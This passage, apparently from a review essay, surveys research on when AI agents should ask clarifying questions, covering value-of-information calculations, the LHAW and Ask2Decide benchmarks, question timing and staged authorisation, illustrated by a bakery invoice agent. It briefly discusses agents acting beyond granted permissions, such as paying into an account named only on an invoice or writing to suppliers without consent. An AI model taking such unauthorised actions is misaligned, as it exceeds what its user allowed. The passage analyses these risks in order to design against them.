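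Matsnev tested this with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. The study measured performance by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and seldom about complete ones. When the models used two scores, they averaged an F1 of 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop. When they used a single confidence score that the agent could look back on at later steps, they averaged 0.50 and 0.21.

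The models behind these averages differed widely. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked questions on 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%, although both had the same instructions. All five models were also overconfident about their actions. Extra self-assessment also seemed to distract the models from the task. Average success across all the tests was 28.6% with a single score that the agent did not keep in view and 27.0% with two scores. The drop is small, but Matsnev found failed attempts in which much of the agent's reasoning was about whether the request was complete and little was about what to do next.

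For the bakery, this method might well flag "deals with", but it is less likely to flag access to the whole mailbox. She states plainly that the invoices are in her email, so her meaning is clear, but the agent could still have far more access than she expects. A model told to check whether the *goal* is complete may not check what else its login can open.

### Removing information and watching what happens

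A model's rating of its own uncertainty is still only an opinion. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, instead took complete tasks, removed details, and ran agents on what was left. They sort missing information into four kinds:

- **Goal:** what the agent should produce and what counts as finished, such as whether "deals with" means filing or paying.
- **Constraint:** the rules, limits and methods it should follow, such as which invoices count as overdue.
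- **Input:** the data, file or tool it should use, such as which of two mailboxes receives the invoices.
- **Context:** the background it needs to understand the request, such as who "the regulars" are.

A payment limit would fit under constraints, but none of the four kinds covers what an agent may access or what it should do when blocked. Pu and colleagues drew them from failures in office tasks, which were judged on whether the agent produced the right result.

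Their method begins with a language model that picks out each removable detail and gives it two scores. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 1 if the right value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could discover it by looking around, and 0 if somebody would have to tell it. The priority of a detail is then

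priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

so a detail ranks high only if it matters and the agent can't work it out.

These scores are predictions, so the researchers check them by running each shortened task several times. They call a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and *benign* if the agent reliably fills it in correctly. They also discard shortened requests that have become different but complete tasks. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has completed the new request correctly.

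The finished collection has 285 incomplete variants of tasks from three existing tests. Five models attempted the variants from two of the tests, and four attempted those from the third, which are code repairs. Each model had three tries at each variant. The table gives the average share of tasks on which at least one try succeeded. When agents could ask questions, a simulated user answered only those about the missing details.

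| Type of task | Complete request | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using connected online services (100 variants) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work in a simulated company (85 variants) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Repairing code (100 variants) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The researchers chose the mix of serious and harmless gaps, so the averages don't show how often real requests fail for lack of information. The results for each type of gap are more informative. In the online services tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time with outcome-critical gaps when it asked no questions, and 70% when it asked them. With benign gaps, questions raised its success rate from 90% to 100%.

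In the same tasks, missing constraints lowered success the most overall. When agents asked no questions, their success rate fell to between 31% and 37%, depending on the model. With missing context it stayed at 75% or above, though only about a dozen variants lacked context. Agents can often infer what a phrase means from their surroundings, but they can't find a threshold that exists only in the user's head, such as a payment limit.

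Agents that could ask questions did not always notice that they should. In the code repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts.

### Scoring three of the bakery's choices

The priority formula gives sensible results for some of the owner's choices and a bad one for another. These scores are illustrative, using the definitions in Pu and colleagues:

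- **The name of the folder for paid invoices.** A different name is a cosmetic matter, and the agent can look at her existing folders for a pattern. The priority is 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0, so the agent can choose a name.
- **Whether the agent may pay invoices or only prepare payments.** A wrong guess defeats the purpose of the job, and nothing in the mailbox gives the answer. The priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the highest possible.
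- **Whether the agent can read the whole mailbox.** The agent will process the invoices equally well either way, so criticality is 0, and the priority is 0 however hard her preference is to guess.

The formula gives the sick notes the same priority as the folder name because it measures criticality by whether the *task* fails. A set-up helper should measure it by how much a wrong choice would harm the owner or anyone else. Criticality for the mailbox then rises to 1. If a careful agent could partly guess that she wants her staff's health kept private, guessability is 0.5 and the priority is 0.5. Whether the agent should ask also depends on how much trouble the question would be for her, and on whether the agent can take the narrower access without asking.

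Trials also have to include failures. A rule about repeated payments makes no difference on a day when the bank's website works, so if trials cover only normal conditions, leaving the rule out will seem benign. The experiments in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* come closer to testing this than LHAW does, because a wrong guess in them could do real damage.

### Why vague wording can be worse than silence

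Pu and colleagues also compared ways of hiding details in 233 trial versions of the office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when they deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague words such as "the file". Every attempt failed in 146 versions with deletion and in 173 with vague words. More generic phrases, such as "appropriate format", gave a success rate of 27.5%, close to the rate for deletion.

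Their explanation is that a vague phrase often leads an agent to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a deleted detail may leave a gap the agent can notice. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the comparison used only one model and measured success, not whether the agent noticed the gap. The explanation fits the bakery's request, where "deals with" takes the place of an instruction but doesn't say what to do with the invoices. If the owner had written "Set up something for the supplier invoices in my email", the missing instruction would be hard to overlook.

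An agent can find the choices a request leaves open by replacing each important word with more specific ones. For example, if "files", "pays" and "queries" could all replace a verb in the request and would lead to different actions, that verb leaves a choice open, even if it sounds natural.

### Trying out cases

The agent could also process last month's invoices several times and compare what it would have done. If one run pays the flour supplier and another only files the invoice, the instructions have a gap. Agreement between runs proves less. In LHAW, the researchers could tell a correct guess from a consistent mistake because they had the complete original task to check against, but the bakery's agent has only the owner's incomplete instructions. If every run replies to suppliers in the owner's name, the comparison won't reveal that she might object, so she has to see the cases herself.

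*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows people such cases while they write instructions for a chatbot in their online community. A language model searches the instructions for three kinds of problem and writes a sample message that would expose each one. Members see how the bot would respond, mark the response as good or bad, and revise the instructions. The system reruns the saved cases after each revision so fixing one problem doesn't bring back another.

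The three kinds of problem all have equivalents in the bakery:

- **Ambiguous wording.** "Pay regular suppliers" leaves open what to do about a chocolate maker who delivers every December and at no other time.
- **Wording that is too narrow.** "Ask me about any invoice over $300" does not cover a $500 order that the supplier splits into two invoices.
- **Unintended consequences.** "Query every price rise" could send a small farm that has supplied her for years a stiff automatic email over a few cents.

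In a validation study, participants found that these cases revealed more ways to improve the bot than ordinary test cases did. Kuo and colleagues then had six communities use the system for five days. The bots answered only single messages, so a bad response did little harm. The study does not show how many serious problems the cases missed. The method suits inexperienced users because they can judge a specific response without knowing which setting produced it.

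For the bakery, last month's invoices are a good start but probably don't include a forged change of bank details or a website that froze halfway through a payment. The helper can write those cases from the checklist of choices about access, autonomy and failure, with at least one for each choice. It should run them on copies, with sending and paying switched off, so that testing whether the agent might pay the dairy twice can't cause a real payment.

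## Deciding which choices are worth a question

A helper may find thirty open choices in the bakery owner's request, but the owner will not sit through thirty questions. The priority formula in LHAW can rank the choices, but it doesn't set a stopping point. Decision theory has had a rule for this since the 1960s. Under that rule, a helper asks a question only if the expected improvement in the decision, called the *value of information*, outweighs the burden on the person answering.

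### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents built on language models. The agent starts with a belief, b, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want. If θ is one of those possibilities and a is an action, the utility U(θ, a) is how good the result would be for her, with losses as negative numbers. The expected utility of an action is its average over the possibilities:

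EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = the highest EU(a | b) among the available actions

Suppose it asks a question, q, first. Each possible answer, y, would change its belief to a new one, b_y, and the agent would then choose the best action again. It doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

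The agent should ask a question q if its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than c, the burden of the question on the user. If several questions meet this condition, the agent should ask the one with the largest difference between VoI(q) and c, then recalculate after the user answers.

An answer never has negative value on these definitions, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly. The value is zero if no possible answer would change what the agent does.

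An agent can pay invoices automatically or hold each payment until the owner approves it. The figures in this example are invented and cover the agent's first week. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants to approve payments. An automatic payment she didn't want causes her 100 units of trouble, holding payments she would have let through causes 5, and a question causes 2.

- If the agent pays without approval, its expected loss is 0.7 × 100 = 70.
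- If it holds the payments, its expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

Holding is far better, so V(b) is −1.5. A perfectly reliable answer would remove that loss, so it is worth 1.5. This is less than 2, so the agent should hold the payments without asking.

The agent doesn't need to ask, even though it is unsure about something important, because it can hold the payment with little harm. Holding is the best action whether the loss from an unwanted payment is 10 or 10,000, so the answer is worth 1.5 in either case. The loss from holding a payment needlessly matters much more. If that loss were 10, perhaps because the user would miss a supplier's discount for prompt payment, the answer would be worth 3 and the agent should ask.

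For the same reason, a question is worth more when the choice it settles will last longer. Over ten weeks, the loss from needless holding would be 50, and the answer would be worth 15. Set-up choices often last for months, so a helper that counts only the first week's losses will ask too few questions.

The owner might speak up long before ten weeks had passed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, allows for this by comparing the value of asking now with the value of acting and being corrected later. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best version asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it needed only 3.6 questions and corrections combined, and its answers were about as good. The other methods needed more clarification in total when corrections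 were possible. But a correction is only useful if the mistake can still be fixed. The owner can release a payment that the agent has held, but she may not be able to recall one it has sent.

### Acting, asking or holding back

The idea of weighing whether to ask, act or do nothing reached everyday software in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

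Horvitz derives two thresholds from the utilities of each response when the person does and doesn't want the service. Below the lower threshold, the program does nothing. Above the upper one, it acts. In between, it asks. The bakery's figures also give two thresholds, assuming she answers reliably:

| Chance that the owner wants to approve payments | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pay automatically | The expected loss from paying is under 2 |
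| 2% to 60% | Ask | Paying and holding would both lose more than 2 |
| Above 60% | Hold without asking | The expected loss from holding is under 2 |

The agent should ask even if it is 97% sure she doesn't want approval, because a 3% chance of losing 100 is a larger expected loss than asking. If it is 70% sure she does want approval, it should not ask.

LookOut's thresholds came from default utilities, but users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. If the program couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user finish the job. This follows one of Horvitz's twelve principles, that under uncertainty a system may do better by "doing less" but doing it correctly. For the bakery, the agent could prepare a payment without sending it.

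Several of the other principles also affect whether a question is worth asking. A system should consider the harm of bothering someone needlessly and how busy they are, make wrong guesses easy to reject, let people start and stop the service easily, and remember recent exchanges. Horvitz supports these principles mainly by showing how LookOut applies them. The paper includes timing data from several users but doesn't test whether people were better off with LookOut than without it.

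### When the answer may be wrong

So far the owner's answers have been perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that the flour mill has charged for twelve sacks and the delivery note shows ten. The agent can pay for ten, or pay for twelve because the mill will bring the other two next time. It considers the two equally likely to be right, and a mistake costs 20. Without asking, it expects to lose 10 whichever it chooses. The value of her answer depends on how often the answer is right:

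| Chance that her answer is right | Expected loss after asking | Value of the answer | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 70% | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | Break-even |
| 55% | 9 | 1 | No |

She knows her own trade, so the main risk is that she will misunderstand the question. If the agent asks whether to "apply partial settlement to the quantity variance", her answer may be little better than a guess. If it asks whether to pay for the ten sacks that came or the twelve on the bill, she will probably get it right. A question that fails the test may therefore need better wording, and the agent should try that before dropping it.

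Unreliable answers are an even bigger problem in the first case. If she misreads the question about automatic payments 30% of the time, her answer is useless, because even after she replies "just pay them", there is still a 50% chance that she wants approval, and the agent should keep holding the payments.

In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model predicts how the user would answer a question if she had a particular preference. If the prediction wrongly assumes that she understands the question, the method will overestimate how useful her answer would be.

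### Confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions

A simpler rule is to keep asking until the model is, say, 90% confident, but this sets the same threshold for naming a folder as for making a payment of several thousand dollars. Asking a fixed number of questions wastes the user's time when the request is clear and may leave choices unresolved when it is vague.

Dong and colleagues compared these rules with the value of information, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 medical conditions for a reward of 10. In two other tasks, it predicted which flight a person would choose, and shopped online for someone whose request lacked details. The model itself estimated the probabilities, generated likely answers to each question, and revised the probabilities for each answer.

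The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers had chosen the best of several settings for the alternatives in hindsight, for each task and question penalty. The table shows Gemini's scores in the guessing games after subtracting the penalty for its questions.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
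| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (stop at 50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The best alternative changes as the penalty for asking a question rises, so a developer who picks one threshold in advance will often pick the wrong one. But the bottom two rows show a weakness of the new rule. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. At the highest penalty, Gemini did worse than an agent that never asks, which suggests that its estimates of the answers' value were too high.

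One pair of games illustrates how the stakes affect when a value-of-information agent stops asking questions. In the animal game, it stopped after about eight questions with the right animal, at only 55% confidence, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold went on to the seventeenth. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped at the ninth question with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right. Dong and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the results don't show how often this happens.

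Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, meaning how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matters. For the bakery, such a system might ask which town's mill office sent an invoice, even if the agent would pay the same account either way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that chose questions by information gain but was otherwise the same. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level gave answers about as good as REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

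REVOIR was also tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of the user's unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The study tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users, and limited the number of optional questions. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, but kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement from unlimited questions. With a value-of-information check added under the same limits, three GPT models chose worse questions and scored 4.6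 points lower out of 100 for the same burden on the user.

Unlike the calculation above, their check scored a question by how much the answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, and left out how bad a mistake would be. That makes it closer to information gain, and the researchers say they did not test the original method. But another of their findings is harder to set aside, because the original method also depends on a model's estimates. Among the questions the check approved, its estimate of a question's value had no correlation with the value given by a separate model, which had been validated against human judgments.

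### Whether agents ask about what matters

To measure whether an agent asks the right questions, a researcher needs to know what each answer was worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by using tasks that software can solve exactly. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts.

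In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records give 11:40 as the return deadline for vehicle 1, but the operator knows that today it is 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan, which already brings vehicle 2 back in time. Tang and colleagues call such look-alike facts *twins*. Similarly, if the bakery's agent pays bills every Friday, it needs to know that the dairy now wants payment within three days, but not that the egg farm has cut its terms from 30 days to 20.

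The researchers measure the importance of a fact by *minimax regret*, a criterion that needs no probabilities. They score each plan's loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan nobody could carry out. For each plan, they take the larger of its losses with and without the fact, and then find the plan for which this figure is smallest:

regret of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

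The regret is zero if one plan is best in both cases. Wang and Boutilier had earlier used the same criterion to choose questions about people's preferences, so as to reduce the worst-case regret with as few questions as possible. In the bakery's payment example, paying automatically could lose 100 and holding could lose 5, so holding is the safest action and the regret is 5. This is higher than the answer's expected value of 1.5 because minimax regret doesn't depend on how unlikely the worst case is.

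Four models took the test, with a simulated operator that answered only questions about specific things. "Any other constraints?" got no information.

| Model | Questions per task | Important facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | First plans nobody could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
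| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. They could solve most of the problems when given the facts, but often failed to find those facts themselves. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of their unimportant twins, so they were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered. Even that advantage is uncertain, because each model attempted each task once and the margins of error overlap.

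The advantage disappeared on 17 of the largest tasks, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there (11.2 per task) than on the smaller ones. It uncovered 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

The bakery is much simpler than a fleet of vans, and a good checklist would give the helper a place to start. But the helper has no solver to work out which of the user's answers would change the best set-up. It could approximate one by drafting the set-up twice, once for each likely answer to a question, and dropping the question if the drafts are the same.

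### How people answer, and how simulated users do

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. People's replies averaged 24 characters, against 35 for an ordinary simulated operator. The larger difference was in how they responded when the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for the simulated operator.

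The researchers then built a second simulated operator that gave each kind of reply about as often as people did. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. The four models in the table interacted with this second operator.

An owner who sees that the agent has held the dairy's payment may well reply "No, not that one" without explaining why. That reply shows that the hold was wrong, but not whether the owner's rule concerns the dairy, small amounts or bills due this week. REVOIR's results with corrections came from a simulated user instructed to correct wrong answers, so they may understate the drawbacks of acting first with real people. An agent that relies on corrections should at least follow a bare "no" with one question about what it should have done.

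The software in this study also showed people whether each plan would work, and an optional assistant pointed them to the relevant fact. The owner won't have this help, and without the check she might approve a bad plan.

### Who sets the costs

The researchers decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal in their experiments. Somebody also has to decide how bad an unwanted payment is compared with a needless question in the bakery, and the owner can't be expected to put a number on it.

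People differ too much for one scale, set by the developer, to work well for everybody. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) give an example from prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had used a single set of values for all patients, which led them to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about each outcome.

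They treated her values as another uncertainty. The system starts from the range of values found in similar people. It repeatedly asks the question about her values with the highest value of information and updates its estimate, stopping when its advice is unlikely to be much worse than the best advice for her. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the system needed on average only two to four questions with a loose stopping rule and six to nine with a strict one. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* explains that so few can be enough because many preferences have no bearing on the decision and others affect it too little to be worth asking about.

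The system used values that researchers had already collected from 51 pregnant women, so the study tested the choice of questions without interviewing anyone new. A developer of invoice agents may have no such data about bakery owners, but one feature of the method would still apply. The questions it chose were usually far from the point at which the woman would have found the two options equally good, which made them easier to answer. If a bakery owner says she would rather approve ten payments needlessly than have one go out wrongly, the agent has enough information to hold payments for her approval, even if she never puts a number on the harm of an unwanted payment.

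The cost of a question, c, is also hard to set. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users limit how many words they will read and write per message. Zhang and colleagues assign each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it is avoidable. When two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the higher-cost one more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Pointless questions accounted for nearly all of this effect, and long ones for very little.

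The same question is also a greater burden when other work competes for the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human, so an agent that looks for an answer itself leaves her free to help with another task. If the owner also has an agent for staff rotas, a question about butter prices may delay her answer about who is opening the shop.

Whoever sets c strongly influences the result. A company that advertises an agent as needing no attention has a reason to set c high, and then almost no question will seem worthwhile. The owner is unlikely to see c, so she needs a plain setting such as "ask me more" or "ask me less", much as LookOut's users could adjust its thresholds.

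### Rare disasters

Suppose the agent could tidy the owner's inbox by permanently deleting old invoice emails. Keeping them does her 3 units of harm through clutter. There is a small chance that she will need the originals for a tax inspection, in which case losing them would do 4,000 units of harm.

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, deleting has an expected loss of 4 and keeping has one of about 3. Her answer is worth about 3, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, deleting has an expected loss of 0.4, and the agent should delete the emails without asking. The decision therefore depends on whether a language model can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and there is little reason to think it can. Dong and colleagues found that their models were less well calibrated on medical diagnosis than on guessing animals, and the probabilities in those tasks were large.

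The model may also leave out the disaster altogether. On the factual questions, REVOIR used five interpretations of the request at a time. A possibility outside those five doesn't affect the calculation, however harmful it would be.

Minimax regret avoids this difficulty if someone has listed the disaster as a possible outcome. The user could lose 3 if the agent keeps the emails and 4,000 if it deletes them, so the agent keeps them, and nobody has to estimate a probability. But an agent that applied this criterion to everything could hardly act, because almost any email *could* start a lawsuit. It seems best to reserve it for actions whose effects could be both severe and hard to undo, and to use expected values elsewhere. Often the agent can choose a cautious default, such as archiving the emails, and then it has no need to ask.

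### Questions that matter only together

The calculation values one question at a time and assumes that the agent will act after the answer, so it can make a useful pair of questions look worthless. Suppose paying regular suppliers automatically would save the owner 20, but only if she is happy with the idea and someone always checks the delivery before the invoice arrives. If either condition fails, automatic payment would cost her 100. The agent gives each condition an independent 50% chance.

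If the agent learns that she is happy with the idea, paying automatically still has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, so it keeps holding payments. The same is true if it learns only that someone checks every delivery. Each answer alone is worth zero, so an agent that considers the questions separately will never ask either. But there is a 25% chance that both conditions hold, so the two answers together are worth 0.25 × 20 = 5. The agent needs to ask the second question only if the answer to the first is yes, which lowers the expected cost of asking to 3.

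The value of learning a fact can depend on which other facts are known. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an extreme example, in which neither of two facts alone reveals anything about the result, but together they determine it. Krause and Guestrin explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that an agent may need several observations to "convince" itself to change its action. In a practical case from Ask2Decide, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to the plan by itself, but did once the other missing facts were known. Conversely, the early return of vehicle 1 mattered a great deal by itself but hardly at all once the other facts were known.

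Checking every combination of thirty questions is impractical. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes a shortcut for when no single question seems worth asking on its own. The system ranks the questions by net value, then evaluates the first two as a group, the first three, and so on. If any group is worth asking, the system asks the first question in the ranking. This can miss good combinations because it tests only groups that start from the top of the list. A developer can do some of the work in advance by marking set-up choices that belong together, such as automatic payment and delivery checks.

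### Questions the agent should ask anyway

The proof that an answer never has negative value applies to questions that change only what the agent knows. Some questions also give it permission to act. Suppose the helper is 99% sure that the owner would let it write to suppliers in her name, and that a wrong guess would cause 20 units of embarrassment. Her answer is worth at most 0.2 units, so by this calculation the helper should not ask. But correctly predicting that she would agree does not give it her permission, and some of the students studied by Pochampally and colleagues regretted unauthorised actions that had turned out well.

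A developer can handle this by listing the actions that always require the user's permission and using the value of information for everything else. This is simpler than adding a penalty for acting without permission, which would give the same email one utility if the agent had asked and another if it hadn't. The formula above doesn't allow for that. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' limits apply only to optional questions, so identity checks and confirmations that the business's policy requires don't count towards the total.

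Their tests used an existing policy, but someone has to write one for the bakery. It should be short, because an owner who must consent to everything has delegated very little. It could reasonably require her consent for the first payment to any new account and the first message sent in her name. Access to her staff's sick notes is harder to decide, because the notes are about people who aren't part of the conversation, and her permission may not be enough.

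One answer can cover a whole class of actions, for example "You may write to these six suppliers about missing invoices, but not about prices." Dong and colleagues add that users should be free to decline a question or tell the agent to proceed without an answer. A user who tells the agent to go ahead and write to the suppliers has given permission, but a user who just closes the question has not.

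## Asking before the start or during the task

A useful question can come too late or too early. If the bakery's agent guesses that "deals with" means filing, and learns on Friday that the owner wanted the invoices paid, it has to go back over a week of work. Asking on the first day would avoid that, but the agent can't yet ask about the flour mill's second billing address, because it hasn't opened an invoice and doesn't know the address exists. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the request.

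### How an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model what happens as work builds up on a guess. Their term *commitment*, C(t), means the share of the agent's actions up to point t that depend on the missing information. If VOI(t) is the value of the answer at that point, then

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose telling the agent at the start whether to file or pay is worth 10 units. If the agent has taken 20 actions and 5 of them depended on its guess, commitment is 0.25 and the answer is worth at most 7.5 units. If 16 depended on the guess, the answer is worth at most 2. The value may be even lower, because fitting new information into existing work takes effort.

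The researchers expected the value lost by asking later to depend on what information was missing. The goal affects nearly every action, so an answer about it should lose value fast. A missing input, such as the location of a file, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by searching. The agent may not discover a missing constraint, such as a payment limit, until after breaking it.

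The bound is too crude to calculate with. It counts all actions equally, so one wrong payment among 20 actions gives a commitment of only 0.05, even if the money can't be recovered. It can also exaggerate the loss. If the agent's first action rests on the guess, commitment is 1 and the bound puts the answer's value at zero, even though nearly the whole job remains. For the bakery, a better rule is to ask before the first action that would be hard to undo, however many harmless ones come before it.

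### Supplying the answer at different points

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and supplied the missing details partway through, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The agents could not ask for anything. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model had needed with a complete request. The agents also attempted each task with the complete request and with the missing details never supplied. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs with four models. For two of the three sets of tasks, the table shows how often at least one of three tries succeeded.

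| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online services | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, online services | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
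| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the online services tasks, learning the goal at the 10% point nearly doubled success, from 0.40 to 0.78, but most of that benefit was gone by the 30% point. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action or two. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further detail the models chose the wrong format. An agent that learned the right format at the start used it. When the models learned it at the halfway point, two of the three had to throw away three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

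Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task. Their online services results support this only weakly, since an answer 30% or 50% of the way through recovered only about an eighth of the difference between having the information from the start and never having it. The code repair results support the conclusion better.

The abstract also states that after the midpoint, any answer leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The code repair results contradict this. Agents that learned a constraint at the 90% point had a success rate of 0.68, against 0.56 for those that never learned it. For goals, the rates were 0.71 and 0.46. The best support for the claim comes from inputs in online services, where the success rate was 0.25 with a late answer and 0.33 without one, but this is based on only 28 combinations of task and model. Many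 of the differences in the table could be chance. In the researchers' significance tests, answers reliably helped only when the task would have failed without the missing information, and only up to the 30% point. These results don't suggest that an agent halfway through the invoices should keep quiet about a missing payment limit.

The third set of tasks, office work in a simulated company, was too hard to show much. Even with complete requests, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time.

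The researchers used the same office tasks to see when models ask questions unprompted. They warned the models that information might be missing and gave them a tool for asking, then ran 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues judge all three to be badly timed for questions about goals. But answers about goals made no measurable difference in the office tasks at any point, so that judgement relies on other work to establish the right time to ask. Gemini can be faulted without that evidence because it never asked at all. Newer models may do better, but a developer would be wise to build the opening questions into the set-up rather than leave their timing to the model.

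### Permission to look around first

Permissions are especially hard to set in advance, because an agent may have to look inside an account to find out what access the job requires. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) propose *staged authorisation*, in which the user first allows limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a way to do the job with the access it already has. If it needs more access, it asks the user to decide on that separately.

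At the bakery, the owner might first let the agent read messages from six suppliers she names. It finds that five attach their invoices and that the sixth, the mill, posts them on a website that requires a login. The agent could ask the mill to email copies, and would ask her for the login only if the mill refused.

Zhou and Zhang put this as a search for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

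A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the user has granted. If no such plan exists, the agent can request a specific addition, offer a more modest result or ask for clarification. The order matters because a permission can be essential to one plan and unnecessary for the job. If the agent has already decided to send every invoice to an outside scanning service, it will tell the owner that it needs permission to share her invoices, and she has no way of knowing that it could have read them itself.

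They also distinguish between making a choice within what the owner has permitted and expanding what is permitted. For example, the agent can use the owner's address book to check which of two email addresses belongs to the mill. But if an invoice lists a new account for payment, paying into that account would go beyond what the owner has allowed, and the agent cannot treat the invoice as permission to do so.

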